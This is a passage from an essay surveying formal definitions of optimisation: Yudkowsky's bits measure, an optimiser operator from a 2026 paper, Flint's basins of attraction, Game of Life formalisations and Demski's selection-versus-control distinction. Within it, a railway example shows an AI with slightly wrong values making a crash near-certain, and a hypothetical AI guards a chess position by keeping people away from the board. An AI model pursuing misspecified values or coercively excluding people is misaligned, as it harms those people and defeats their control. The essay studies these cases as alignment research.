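Armstrong's own post raises two other problems. He asks what exactly "a million random tries" means, which is a question about the baseline. He also objects that the measure shows how hard a solution is to find, but not how good it is. He says an AI is not one to fear if its solution is ten thousand bits harder to find than the human one but only slightly better.

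One reply was that the measure should behave this way, since the case shows only that little improvement is possible in that direction. Suppose solutions are worth between 0 and 1, and half of them are worth at least 0.99. A single bit is enough to reach 0.99, and another hundred bits can add at most 0.01 because there is little left to gain, not because the optimiser is weak. This is a fair account of what the number of bits means, but it doesn't answer Armstrong's complaint, because anyone worried about an AI wants to know how much difference it will make.

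A process can also have enormous effects and still get a low score. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post imagined an AI whose only goal is that a certain coin doesn't land heads on its next toss. It can score only about 1 bit, because the coin would probably avoid heads about half the time anyway. The score stays the same if the AI vaporises the coin and then builds a Dyson sphere, a vast structure that collects a star's energy, to power an endless check that the coin is gone. If there is a sound way to include a utility function in the measure, it could account for the sizes of gains, but here it would also have to cover the side effects.

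### Two buttons and a robot

A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* described two buttons, one that brings about the best possible world and one that delivers a taco. Pressing either takes the same effort, but pressing the first can score much higher. The commenter called the measure "behaviorist" because it depends on which state the world reaches and not on how it got there.

Yudkowsky's readers had encountered a similar problem in 2008. If someone tells the village idiot the password to an enormous abandoned bank account, the idiot gains more optimisation power than Einstein, but nobody would call him more intelligent. Yudkowsky avoids that conclusion by defining intelligence as efficient optimisation across many domains, rather than a number of bits in one domain. A password doesn't provide that broader ability, but the idiot still scores highly for optimisation.

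Another commenter objected to defining anything by surprise, saying it would be strange to define an atom by how well the hypothesis "an atom is happening" predicts the world. The reply was that Yudkowsky's number measures optimisation but doesn't define it. Optimisation is instead defined, as Altair proposed, as a system's state moving up an ordering. Length similarly measures objects, but nobody defines an object as a thing that has length.

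This addresses the complaint about atoms but not the one about buttons, which is that the measure gives the wrong amount. A different baseline helps more with that complaint. If the baseline is pressing one of the two buttons at random, the better button scores 1 bit and the taco scores 0. The rest of the improbability is then attributed to whatever made such a remarkable button available.

Being able to predict that a machine will succeed doesn't lower its optimisation score, because the score depends only on what would happen without the machine. For example, the owner of a robot that tidies rooms might think a room has a 1 in 2,048 chance of being tidy without it. If the robot tidies the room, it scores 11 bits, even if the owner was certain it would succeed. The example was a response to the worry that optimisation would disappear for anyone who understands a machine completely and so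 isn't surprised by what it does. One could even observe the alternative instead of imagining it, by setting up the same messy room twice and putting the robot in it only once.

### Improbability as evidence

Yudkowsky also wants to use the score as evidence. He says that if a result would be very surprising without optimisation, it strongly suggests that an optimisation process produced it. A commenter thought this repeated a mistake people make with p-values, which is to use the probability of a result at least this extreme instead of the probability of the result itself.

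Under Bayes' rule, we multiply the odds that an optimiser is present by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the exact result with an optimiser divided by its probability without one. Suppose we know that any optimiser would score at least 100 bits, and the actual result scores 10. An optimiser would never produce this result, so the likelihood ratio is 0 and the result rules out an optimiser, even though only one random result in 1,024 would be at least as good.

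The commenter conceded that the reasoning works if an optimiser is equally likely to achieve any number of bits. Suppose an optimiser's score is equally likely to fall in each one-bit interval from 0 to 100. The probability of a score between 10 and 11 is then 1 in 100 with an optimiser and, if the outcomes are fine-grained enough, 1 in 2,048 by chance. Such a score is about 20 times as likely with an optimiser, and this ratio doubles with each further bit. A high score can therefore be excellent evidence of an optimiser, but only when combined with some expectation of what optimisers achieve. The score still measures how rare a success is without that expectation.

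*What is optimization power, formally?* (2014) is more dismissive, describing the proposal as ordinary Bayesian inference applied to the vague idea of an "optimization process". It says the proposal can't be used, for instance, to identify how fast AI is developing.

### An optimiser as an operation

Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, define an optimiser without reference to any particular result. Their optimiser is an operation Ω with three inputs. One is a value function g, which gives each state of the world a number. Another is a starting distribution p, which has full support, meaning roughly that it leaves no part of the state space without some probability. The last is a number k, zero or greater, for optimising power. The output, Ω_k(g, p), is a new distribution over states. It has to meet four conditions:

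1. With no optimising power, nothing changes: Ω₀(g, p) = p.
2. More power never lowers the expected value of g. If j < k, the expected value under Ω_j(g, p) is less than or equal to the expected value under Ω_k(g, p).
3. For every number M below the supremum of g (the highest value that g reaches or approaches), the probability that g(x) > M tends to 1 as k tends to infinity.
4. The expected value of g tends to that supremum as k tends to infinity.

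When values have no limit, an operation can meet one of the last two conditions without meeting the other. Suppose an operation with power k gives probability 1/k to a state worth k² and the remaining probability to worthless states. As k increases, the expected value, which is k, grows without limit, but the result becomes almost certain to be worthless. Condition 3 excludes this. Philosophers disagree about whether such a gamble is a bad one, as Cross and colleagues acknowledge.

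Condition 4 deals with rare disasters. Cross and colleagues describe an operation that nearly always reaches excellent states but has a shrinking chance of reaching ever worse ones, so its expected value falls without end. Condition 2 already rules this out, but a milder version can satisfy the first three conditions and still fail the fourth. In this version, the operation reaches a state worth −k with probability 1/k and otherwise reaches one of the best states, worth 0, so its expected value stays at −1 however large k becomes.

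When g is bounded, conditions 3 and 4 are equivalent. For example, if g lies between 0 and 1 and exceeds 0.9 with 99% probability, its expected value is at least 0.891. Conversely, if its expected value is 0.99, the probability that g is 0.9 or less is at most 10%.

The Boltzmann optimiser is one operation that qualifies when there are finitely many states. It multiplies each state's starting probability by e^(kg(x)), then rescales the results to sum to 1. The table shows its effect on three fair coins, where the value g(x) is the number of heads. The last column gives the average score on Yudkowsky's measure.

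| Power k | Probability of HHH | Average number of heads | Average score in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.125 | 1.50 | 0.82 |
| 1 | 0.39 | 2.19 | 1.63 |
| 2 | 0.68 | 2.64 | 2.33 |
| 5 | 0.98 | 2.98 | 2.96 |

The two kinds of power differ because the score in bits can't exceed 3 here, while k has no upper limit. k also has no fixed unit, since relabelling every k as 2k gives an operation that still meets all four conditions. An operation could even do nothing until k reached a billion and then jump to the best state. The definition therefore gives no way to compare the strength of two real systems, which Yudkowsky's measure is at least meant to allow.

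This definition has the advantage that a system can't qualify just because an observer chose a target afterwards to suit the result. The conditions must hold for every value function and every starting distribution. The four-state funnel described earlier isn't an optimiser, even if an observer calls D its target, because it always ends in D, even when the value function ranks A highest. The cycle isn't one either, since it never settles in any state, whichever value function is chosen.

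Cross and colleagues use this generality to show what can go wrong when an AI optimises for slightly wrong values. In their railway example, an AI sets two switches, and people value the four possible results at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, where 0 is a crash. The AI's value function matches these values for the first three results but gives the crash a value of 1. Any optimiser that meets the conditions will make the crash almost certain as its power grows. If the four results start out equally likely, the Boltzmann optimiser reduces the average value to people from 0.5 at k = 0 to 0.26 at k = 10 and 0.006 at k = 50. The proof needs no assumptions about how the AI works, but it only shows that such a value function exists. It doesn't show that training is likely to produce one.

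Requiring that a system could serve any value function it is given prevents the observer from choosing the target afterwards, but it also excludes most of the familiar examples. A ball in a crater has no input for a value function, and neither does natural selection without a breeder. A thermostat can be set to different temperatures but can't aim for a tidy room. Cross and colleagues don't need to classify these cases, because they are modelling an idealised agent whose power can increase without limit. Describing a thermostat in their terms would mean fixing its value function and dropping the requirement that it could serve any other, which would again let the observer choose the target afterwards.

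## Optimisation as robust movement towards a target

Yudkowsky's score depends only on where a process ends up, whereas Flint's 2020 definition depends on what happens along the way, especially when someone interferes. If a vandal knocks down a half-built wall at night, the builders put it up again the next morning. Three coins that happen to land HHH don't recover like this, because if somebody turns one over, it stays tails.

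### The definition, part by part

*The ground of optimization* defines an optimising system as one that tends to move towards a small set of configurations, called the target set, from any starting point in a larger set that contains it, called the basin of attraction. The system must continue to tend towards the same target set when something disturbs it on its way.

The target set may have one member or many. A ball in a smooth valley has one place to come to rest. In a valley with several hollows, a push may send the ball into a different hollow, which still counts because the ball only has to reach some member of the set. The four-state funnel from earlier also qualifies. Its target set is D, its basin is all four states, and a disturbance that moves it from C back to A only adds two steps. The four-state cycle doesn't qualify because it never narrows to a smaller set.

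Every basin of attraction has an edge, and a system pushed past it stops moving towards the target. A ball placed outside the valley rolls somewhere else, and a house goes unfinished if a fire destroys the site and kills the builders. Flint says that such a system "dies", and he describes an existential catastrophe as life on Earth leaving its own basin.

He acknowledges that this idea is very close to the attractor, an existing concept in dynamical systems theory. His main contribution is to propose that people have attractors in mind when they talk about optimisation, and to work through cases.

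### Why there is no optimiser in it

Flint imagines a sealed chamber that holds timber, a blueprint, food, beds, a power source and people with a reason to build a house. Under the ordinary laws of physics, the contents tend towards an arrangement that includes a house. He asks whether the chamber as a whole, builders included, has this tendency, without first dividing it into an optimiser and what it optimises.

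Flint has two reasons. Some systems don't divide in this way at all, and his main example is a growing tree. Even where a rough division exists, it doesn't follow that each part either is or isn't an optimiser. Flint compares this to asking whether a planet or its star is "doing the orbiting", or whether a car's fuel pump is the true source of its motion because the car won't move without it. He concludes that the question "is X an optimizer?" may have no answer, although he still finds the word useful to people who design intelligent systems.

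The background to Flint's definition is work by Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski on embedded agency, the study of agents that are part of the world they act on. They describe problems that arise from treating an agent as separate from its environment, for instance when the agent has to reason about changing itself. Flint hopes to avoid these problems by starting from whole systems.

A reviewer of the essay thinks this leaves out too much. The reviewer describes agency as optimisation plus learning, which lets an agent steer any of a class of worlds without knowing beforehand which one it is in. A theory of dangerous optimisation that ignores learning, the reviewer says, has to cover spreading bacteria and a self-warming climate, which call for very different remedies from those for AI. Flint treats goal-directed agents as a subset of optimising systems, so he isn't committed to treating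 them all alike. But he doesn't say exactly what puts a system in that subset, and the reviewer is right that his definition alone doesn't settle this.

### Three scales

Flint compares optimising systems by their robustness, duality and retargetability.

A system's robustness depends on how many kinds of disturbance it can withstand, and how large they can be, while still moving towards its target set. A ball in a valley recovers from changes to its position and speed, but not from being carved into a cube. If a capable robot is there to get the ball to the bottom, the system also recovers when someone builds a barrier halfway down, because the robot lifts the ball over it. Flint calls the second system more robust, and he treats the difference between weak and strong optimisation as a matter of degree.

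Flint points out that the robot also brings new weaknesses. Hardly any microscopic change would stop a bare ball from rolling down, but one wrong bit in the robot's memory might leave it useless or make it push the ball uphill. So the system with the robot is more robust to barriers and less robust to memory faults. Ranking the two systems on a single scale requires a view about which disturbances are likely or important.

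Duality is the extent to which one can separate the part of a system that optimises from the part it optimises. A robot that moves a vase is highly dual. The robot can still complete its task if someone shifts the vase, whereas small changes to the robot may disable it. Brittleness does not reliably identify the optimiser, however, because engineers try to remove it. A program that runs on many servers and survives the loss of any one of them would still be the part that optimises.

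Retargetability is how easily a microscopic change can give a system a different target set while leaving it an optimising system. Changing a few of the robot's memory cells can make it move the vase to a different shelf. No comparable change makes the ball settle somewhere else, because that would require reshaping the valley. Flint places a tree between the two, because a new leaf shape would require the same genetic change in all its cells. Turning a thermostat's dial changes its target, and so can a faulty sensor. If the sensor reads two degrees low, the room settles two degrees higher.

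### The square root of two

Flint's most exact example is a short program. It looks for the lowest point of (x² − 2)², which is zero when x² = 2. The slope of this function is 4x(x² − 2), and at each step the program subtracts a thousandth of the slope from its current estimate:

new x = x − 0.001 × 4x(x² − 2)

The first step moves the estimate from 1.0 to 1.004. Each later step closes part of the remaining gap, and after about 1,300 steps the slope is so close to zero that the program stops at 1.41421356.

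Flint finds it remarkable that the program recovers when someone overwrites x while it is running. Most programs crash or give a wrong answer if a central variable is changed this way. If x has reached 1.3 and someone sets it to 5, the next estimates are 4.54 and 4.20, and they keep falling until they reach 1.414. Flint adds that, given time to converge fully, the answer will match the undisturbed one bit for bit. With the stopping rule in his own code, the match is slightly less exact, because the program halts about 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ from the root, below it if x was climbing and above it if x was falling.

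He also says that the starting estimate can be "any number whatsoever", and this is wrong. The rule is easier to follow in the form

new x = x(1.008 − 0.004x²)

If x is above about 15.87, the bracket is negative and the estimate jumps to the other side of zero. If x is above about 22.4, the bracket is below −1, so each jump lands further from zero than the last.

| Starting value | After one step | In the end |
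|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.004 | 1.414 |
| 5 | 4.54 | 1.414 |
| 16 | −0.26 | −1.414 |
| 20 | −11.84 | −1.414 |
| 22 | −20.42 | 1.414 |
| 25 | −37.3 | grows without limit |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

The function has a peak at 0, where the slope is also zero. The estimate therefore never moves, and the program returns 0 because it stops wherever the slope is nearly zero.

Whether 16 belongs to the basin depends on the target set. If the target is any lowest point of the function, both −1.414 and 1.414 count, and 16 is in the basin. If the target is the positive square root of two, which is what the user asked for, 16 and −1 are both outside. The basin for the positive root also has gaps, since it contains 15 and 22 but not 20.

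The size of the basin depends on which starting values one counts. Flint counts every number that the variable can hold. Python stores these numbers in a 64-bit format that is extremely dense near zero. About half the values are more than 22.4 from zero, and the estimate diverges if it starts there. Nearly half are so close to zero that the program stops at once. Fewer than 2% lead to either root. But for the guesses a person would try, the program is as robust as Flint says.

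The program is less robust to changes in its other parts. If the step size is changed from 0.001 to 1, an estimate of 1 goes to 5 and then to −455. With a step size of 0.0001, the estimate diverges only if it starts beyond about 71, but the program needs ten times as many steps. Changing the 2 in the slope formula to a 3 makes the program converge to 1.732, the square root of three, so it is a good example of retargetability.

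### Older accounts of goal-directedness

Cyberneticians would have found most of this familiar. In 1943 Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow published *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, in which they tried to make purpose respectable by describing it in terms of observable behaviour. They called behaviour purposeful if one can interpret it as directed at a final condition, in which the behaving object reaches a definite relation in space or time to another object. They reserved the word "teleological" for purposeful behaviour controlled by negative feedback, such as that of a target-seeking torpedo.

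In 1959 the philosopher Israel Scheffler raised the problem of a cat crouching in front of a mousehole that has no mouse in it. The cat seems plainly to be after a mouse, yet there is no mouse for it to reach a relation with. Flint's definition handles this case a little better, because a target set consists of possible configurations and doesn't require the mouse to exist. But a cat at an empty hole has no tendency to end up with a mouse, so the arrangement lies outside the basin. Any definition based on where a system tends to go will have difficulty with goals the system has no chance of reaching.

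Gerd Sommerhoff, in *Analytical Biology* (1950), looked for the mathematical form of the relation and named it directive correlation. An automatic gun that tracks an aircraft illustrates the idea. The aircraft's course at one moment determines both where the aircraft will be a few seconds later and, through the tracking gear, where the gun will point. If the aircraft had taken another course, both would have been different and the shell would still have hit. Directive correlation therefore requires the response to vary with the circumstances, across a range of alternatives, so that the same result follows. A gun that hits once because the aircraft happens to fly into its fire doesn't meet this condition.

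Ernest Nagel developed the approach in *The Structure of Science* (1961) and in later lectures. He named two marks of goal-directed behaviour, plasticity and persistence. Plasticity means that the system can reach its goal by different paths or from different starting points. Persistence means that changes within the system make up for disturbances that are not too great. In Flint's terms, plasticity is a broad basin, and persistence is continued movement to the target despite disturbance.

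Nagel added a condition that Flint leaves out. A pendulum also returns to its resting place after a push, and Nagel didn't want to count pendulums as goal-directed. So he required the variables that work together to be independent, meaning that any value of one could occur with any value of another. In a heated house, the boiler could be on while the room is hot, and a broken wire would cause this. Matching the boiler to the temperature takes a special arrangement. The force on a pendulum can't vary independently of its displacement, because the displacement determines the force. The same is true of the ball in the valley, which Nagel's condition excludes and Flint accepts as a weak case.

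Nagel's definition fits ordinary speech better, but it isn't always obvious which variables could have been different, especially if we describe the boiler and its wiring as a single physical system in which everything follows from everything else. Flint's definition avoids this problem, but it counts the ball as an optimising system.

The biologist Daniel McShea returned to persistence and plasticity in *Upper-directed systems* (2012). He argues that in seemingly goal-directed systems, a smaller entity moves inside a larger structure that directs it in a general way without fixing its every move. For example, a bacterium swims through food that is more concentrated in one direction. If it turns the wrong way, the gradient is still there to turn it back. McShea therefore looks for the source of direction outside the bacterium, whereas most people would look inside it. Flint would treat the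 bacterium and the food as one system and would not say which directs the other.

The core of Flint's definition repeats Nagel's two marks, persistence and plasticity. Flint also insists on considering whole physical systems, treats computation and construction as cases of the same thing, and, most importantly, adds retargetability. A homing torpedo and a migrating salmon may be equally persistent and plastic, but someone can give the torpedo a new target far more easily. Nagel's marks don't capture this difference, which matters a good deal to anyone who builds machines.

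### How much smaller must the target be?

Flint says the target set must be small relative to the basin but gives no ratio. His test case is the universe, which moves towards maximum disorder. Nearly all possible arrangements of matter are close to maximum disorder, so the target set takes up almost the entire basin. Flint first concludes that the universe is not an optimising system, then suggests that it may be an extremely weak one. The second conclusion is more consistent with his view that optimisation comes in degrees.

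A natural measure of the degree of optimisation is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the basin's size to the target's. For the funnel this is log₂(4/1), or 2 bits. Like Yudkowsky's score, this measure can give dull systems high scores. A program that sets a million bytes of memory to zero scores 8 million bits, while the square-root program, which works on a 64-bit variable, can't score more than 64. One can also inflate any system's score by adding variables to its description that simply go to zero.

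How strongly a system seems to optimise also depends on how its states are described. Suppose a metal bar is hot at one end and cold at the other. If one describes the bar by its temperature at each point, it looks like a strong optimising system, because a vast range of temperature profiles all lead to a single even one. If one counts arrangements of atoms, the bar is as weak a case as the universe, because nearly all arrangements correspond to an even temperature. Flint wants the analysis to start from physical configurations, which favours counting arrangements of atoms. But his own examples, a house and a ball at the bottom of a valley, are large-scale descriptions like the temperature profile.

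Requiring the target to be even slightly smaller than the basin excludes things that merely stay as they are, such as water in a capped bottle. It also excludes some systems that act to keep things as they are. Suppose a capable AI aims only to keep a chess position exactly as it is, and loses interest as soon as anyone moves a piece. It might go to great lengths to keep people away from the board, but the requirement excludes it because its basin and its target both consist of the configurations with the pieces in place.

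Some aims have no set of target states. Flint notes that for a person working to make money, there is no highest possible bank balance, only a gradient. A vehicle built to go as fast as it can is similar. An ordering of outcomes, such as Dovetail uses, handles these cases easily, but it also needs a way to express how tightly the system narrows its future. Otherwise, any rock would count as successful under an ordering that ranks all outcomes equally.

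### Which disturbances count?

The reviewer who said Flint's definition leaves out learning also calls its last part, about disturbances, redundant. A system that is still inside the basin after a disturbance will move to the target anyway, by the definition of a basin, and nobody expects a system pushed outside the basin to recover.

This is correct for a single disturbance, but not for repeated ones. Suppose someone adds 0.01 to the estimate of √2 after every ten steps. No addition takes the estimate near the edge of the basin, but ten steps remove only about 16% of the error, so the estimate ends up 0.05 to 0.06 too high and never reaches √2. A system with a wide basin can therefore still fail to reach its target if something disturbs it often. Its speed of recovery matters here, and none of Flint's scales measures it.

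For many systems, whether they count as optimising depends on how we describe the target. Flint says that balls bouncing on a billiard table are not an optimising system, because moving one of them changes where they all come to rest. This is true of their positions, but their speeds all fall to zero whatever anyone does to a ball in motion. The table therefore does move robustly towards the set of configurations in which every ball is still. Flint's ball in a valley differs only in that its position also converges.

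Flint says a satellite in orbit is not an optimising system, because a nudge puts it into a new orbit and nothing brings it back. Later in the essay, though, he uses a satellite in orbit as an example of a limit cycle, a loop of states that can serve as a target set. His first answer is right for a satellite in empty space. A satellite with thrusters that correct its course does return to its orbit. One without thrusters in the thin upper air slowly descends from a wide range of orbits, so its target is wreckage on the ground, and a working thruster would count as a disturbance.

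The definition also doesn't settle whether a program is an optimising system if it finds √2 in one step, by solving algebraically for where the slope is zero. The program solves the same problem, so it is an optimisation algorithm in the textbook sense, but it has no running estimate to disturb. One could say that it takes the output cell from any previous contents to √2. That would make it an optimising system, along with every program that overwrites a cell with a fixed number.

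### Closed systems

Flint describes an optimising system as physically closed, so that nobody can leave out the part that does the optimising. He acknowledges that if a house is sealed in a chamber, its power source eventually runs down, the house rots, and after a very long time only a uniform mixture of gases remains. Strictly speaking, he says, this means there are no optimising systems. He doesn't find this very serious, because engineers say that a thermostat keeps a house warm without adding that the house will one day decay. He suggests either assuming an external source of power or asking only whether the system moves towards its target up to some time T.

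The time limit solves the problem of decay, but not the problem posed by Liouville's theorem, which rules out convergence of an isolated system's complete state over any length of time. A mushroom growing from spores in a sealed box of soil and air also releases heat, so the target set is larger than the starting set when the system's state is described in full.

An external source of energy is therefore not enough. As Daniel C's account implies, only a subsystem can converge, and it usually also needs surroundings that can absorb its disorder.

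One of Flint's formulations allows for this. In the introduction to the essay, he requires only that the configuration of "some part of the universe" move towards the target. That works, but somebody has to choose the part. Flint wanted to avoid separating the optimiser from what it optimises, but physics requires him to separate the variables that converge from those that absorb the disorder.

### A test in the Game of Life

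In some artificial worlds, different complete states can converge. One is Conway's Game of Life, an endless grid of cells, each live or dead. At every step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are live, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. All other cells are dead at the next step. A board with one live cell and a board with none both lead to an empty board, so the past is not always recoverable and Liouville's theorem has no counterpart.

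Ramana Kumar and Victoria Krakovna used this world in *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* (2021) to define Flint's terms exactly. They matched some of his examples to well-known patterns. A glider, which travels diagonally across the board, resembles the satellite because a collision can redirect it and it doesn't return to its old path. An eater resembles the ball in a valley because it can absorb a glider that runs into it and then recover its shape. A hypothetical mobile eater that searched for patterns to consume would resemble the ball with a robot.

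The grid has no built-in boundary between an agent and its surroundings, so Kumar and Krakovna represent both as patterns of cells. They write c(p) for the board that results from placing a finite pattern p in a context c, with a margin of one cell around the pattern. A property P is any set of boards. The pattern p is robust for P within a set of contexts C if, for every c in C, the board that starts as c(p) reaches P at some step.

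For the eater, P contains only the board with the eater alone on it, and C contains boards with only gliders heading towards the eater. The basin of attraction is the largest C for which the claim holds. One can also fix C and find the smallest P, which is the most specific goal that the pattern's behaviour supports. A system looks more like an optimising system as C gets larger and P gets smaller.

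In this version, disturbances are part of the starting board. For example, the context contains a glider that will hit the pattern at step 50, rather than someone changing the board at that step. This avoids the question of what lies outside the system, but it can't represent every change an outsider could make. Some Life boards have no possible predecessor, so an outsider could create one at step 50, but no starting board could lead to it.

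A pattern p is retargetable for a set of possible goals if there is a single set of contexts C such that, for each goal, some small change to p produces a pattern that is robust for that goal within C. Kumar and Krakovna give the example of a glider gun, a pattern that keeps producing gliders and can be rotated to fire them into any of the four quarters of the board. Another example is a Turing machine, a general-purpose computer, built out of Life cells. Changing the input on its tape changes its output.

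The hardest term to define was "size". A rotation is a small change if one measures the length of its description, but it alters many cells. The size of a property could be the number of boards in it, the number of live cells on those boards, the area that the cells cover, or the length of the shortest program that describes the property. Kumar and Krakovna list such options without choosing one, so one can't yet use their definitions to tell which of two patterns is the stronger optimiser.

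They first counted the empty board as an optimising system, since stray cells too sparse to survive die out and leave it empty again. Then they noticed that any finite pattern is robust in the same way, because such cells can die in the empty space around it without touching it. They corrected the post, remarking that a definition which admits every finite pattern is not very interesting. A commenter suggested keeping the result but separating the causes, arguing that if a lone cell dies far from an eater, two independent systems have each reached a target, and the eater didn't cause the cell's death. That may well be right, but it requires a test for independence that the definitions don't contain.

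Kumar and Krakovna also suspect that there is a trade-off between robustness and retargetability. If a small change to the Turing machine's tape gives the machine a new goal, then a context that makes this change, perhaps through a stray glider, will stop the machine from reaching its original goal. They leave open how far this trade-off extends.

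## Selection and control: two things called optimisation

Flint's definition treats a program that computes √2 and a team that builds a house as the same kind of system. A year earlier, Abram Demski had argued in *Selection vs Control* (2019) that people use "optimisation" for two different kinds of process. Selection tries or evaluates many options and keeps the best, while control follows a single path and steers it along the way. Demski defines neither exactly and explains both through examples. He was replying to *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), which counts a system as an optimiser only if it searches internally.

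### A delivery route and a missile

Demski's model of selection is simulated annealing, a search method named after the slow cooling of hot metal. Suppose a van must visit 20 villages, which it could do in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders. The program starts with any order, swaps two villages and calculates the length of the new route. It keeps the new route if it is shorter. If the new route is d kilometres longer, the program keeps it with probability e^(−d/T), where T is a "temperature" that falls during the search. At T = 10, the program accepts a route that is 10 kilometres longer about 37% of the time, which lets it escape from a route that no single swap can improve. At T = 1, it accepts such a route about once in 22,000 tries. After many rounds, it outputs one route.

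The program can construct any route in the space and evaluate each one directly. A route's length doesn't depend on which routes came up earlier. Only the output matters, because no van drives the bad routes. Demski uses "selection" for processes with these features. The simplest case is a filter that accepts some things and rejects others. A filter is weak because it works only once, whereas natural selection filters repeatedly.

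Demski's model example of control is a heat-seeking missile, whose guidance system moves the fins in response to readings from heat sensors. The missile flies only one path, so it cannot try many and keep the best. The full result comes too late to use, but readings along the way help a great deal. Each turn affects how the flight ends and which turns are still possible, since a missile that has overshot may not have the fuel to come back. *Control vs Selection* (2024) describes a selection version of this task, in which a device could teleport its user to any point in space and back. The user could look for the target one place at a time, and a wrong guess would do no lasting damage.

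### What a thousand tries are worth

Yudkowsky's measure of optimisation depends on how small a target a process hits within a space of possibilities. Demski objects that "space of possibilities" means something different for selection than for control.

Suppose a selection process draws n options at random from a continuous range, so that there are no ties, and keeps the best. On average it scores H(n)/ln 2 bits, where H(n) is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/n.

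A comparison with radioactive decay shows why. A single random draw has a 1/2 chance of scoring more than 1 bit, a 1/4 chance of more than 2 bits, and so on. An atom with a half-life of one minute has the same chances of lasting more than 1 minute, more than 2 minutes, and so on. The atom lasts 1/ln 2 minutes on average, or about 1.44, so a single draw averages about 1.44 bits. The best of n draws corresponds to the longest-lasting of n atoms. The wait for the first decay averages 1.44/n minutes, because any of the n atoms could decay first. The next wait averages 1.44/(n − 1), and so on down to 1.44 for the last atom. These waits add up to 1.44 × H(n).

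| Draws | H(n) | Average score in bits | log₂ n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.44 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.93 | 4.23 | 3.32 |
| 100 | 5.19 | 7.48 | 6.64 |
| 1,000 | 7.49 | 10.80 | 9.97 |
| 1,000,000 | 14.39 | 20.76 | 19.93 |

The last column follows a rule of thumb from Scott Garrabrant, quoted by David Manheim in *Clarifying Thoughts on Optimizing and Goodhart Effects* (2019), that n bits of optimisation means sampling 2ⁿ points. For large numbers of draws, the true average is only about 0.83 bits higher. Garrabrant doubted that random sampling is a good model of most optimisation, and Manheim agrees. Gradient descent, for instance, usually needs far fewer evaluations because it follows the slope. But one can still score a more efficient search by comparing its output with random options. To judge the van's route, someone could generate a million random routes and count how many are at least as short.

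Doing this for the missile requires first deciding what else it could have done. Suppose it strikes within 10 metres of the target. If it could otherwise have landed anywhere within a kilometre, with equal chances for equal areas, the probability of landing that close is (10/1,000)² and the score is 13.3 bits. If the circle has a radius of 5 kilometres, the score is 17.9 bits. If the alternative is the same missile with its fins locked, aimed so well that it would have landed that close one time in eight anyway, the score is 3 bits. None of these alternative flights took place, and nobody can determine which one to use by examining the missile.

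The missile's objective is also open to question. The annealing program contains a rule that gives every route a length, but a controller need not contain one. If an aircraft drops a flare and the missile follows it, the missile has succeeded if its objective was to reach heat, but failed if its objective was to reach the aircraft. Demski says we can measure a controller's power against either objective, or many others, without any of them being the correct one.

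*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) relates this to a general difficulty for embedded agents, which have to optimise an environment that is not of the type "function". An agent can compare a function's outputs for several inputs, but in the world it gets an output only for the action it actually takes.

### Where the line might fall

Selection and control differ in several ways, so Demski looks for the difference that matters most. One candidate is perfect feedback, but it doesn't sort all the familiar cases correctly. It does separate the annealing program, which can measure any route exactly, from a missile, which never gets a full evaluation in time to act on it. However, stochastic gradient descent, the version normally used to train neural networks, estimates the error from a small sample of the data at each step, and a chess program cannot calculate the exact value of most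 moves. Demski still considers both to be selection, and he thinks a thermostat with a perfect thermometer would still be a controller. He does accept that a search becomes more like control as evaluations take more resources. If they took none, the search could check every option and output the best. As they take more, it can check fewer options, and if each took infinite resources, it would have to output one untested option, which is pure control.

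In the comments on *Selection vs Control*, a reader who works on control systems said Demski had the point about resources backwards. Someone who wants to heat a hot tub from 60 to 102 degrees Fahrenheit doesn't need to test different patterns of switching the heater on and off, because none will beat leaving it on until the water is hot enough. On this view, people search when they don't understand how their actions lead to results, and build a controller once they do. Demski replied that search also works best when one understands the situation well. Among games, search is most useful in chess, which has known rules, no chance and no hidden information. The reader is right that control isn't a poor substitute for search, but the chess example shows that search can be useful even when the rules are fully understood, since a program can contain all the rules and still have no formula for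 the best move.

Another possible way to distinguish selection from control is whether one choice affects later ones. A chess player who gives up a queen has different moves available from then on, whereas measuring one delivery route doesn't change the others. Demski's counterexample is the multi-armed bandit, a gambling machine with several levers, or arms, that pay out at unknown rates. Pulling one arm doesn't change what any arm will pay later, yet he regards the problem as control.

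Suppose a machine has two arms, one of which pays £1 on 40% of pulls and the other on 60%, and the player has 100 pulls. If the player only has to name the better arm at the end, it is sensible to pull each one 50 times. If the player keeps the winnings, those 50 pulls on the worse arm earn £10 less on average than they would on the better arm, so it's worth switching to whichever arm looks better before the evidence is conclusive. For Demski, the second game is control because every pull affects the winnings, even though the machine is the same in both games.

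Demski argues that gradient descent still meets this criterion, even though it can move only to points close to its current one. The other options are still available, and only the algorithm's own rule limits the search to a short list. The square-root program described earlier could restart from 5 at any moment without changing the function it minimises.

The bandit example suggests that a better criterion is whether the process is offline or online. In offline optimisation, only the end result matters, so a neural network can perform badly for the first million steps of training. In online optimisation, each result matters as it happens, and conditions may change along the way. A company would hesitate to train a network by gradient descent on a live website, even from a good starting point, because performance can drop sharply before it improves. Demski thinks people make mistakes when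 they ignore this difference. Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, grew out of the online problem, but researchers often use it offline to produce a good agent. He was therefore less surprised that some simpler methods, which treat the whole task as a black box, had beaten reinforcement learning on some problems.

He calls this the best definition so far, but thinks natural selection is a counterexample. He says it is "obviously" selection, yet it looks much more online than offline because it has no trial period.

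Two readers questioned the word "obviously". One went through Demski's list of four features and found that only direct feedback on quality seemed to fit natural selection. Natural selection cannot construct arbitrary organisms, because it only modifies existing ones. An organism's fitness depends on earlier results, since other organisms make up much of its environment. There is also no final output. The other reader added that natural selection cannot go back and cannot reach most possible organisms. If these readers are right, natural selection isn't a counterexample, and the offline criterion still stands. But the criterion would then group natural selection with thermostats, even though natural selection tests enormous numbers of variants in parallel and a thermostat tests none. Natural selection would have one of the two features people most associate with selection, many trials, but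 lack the other, a result that counts only at the end.

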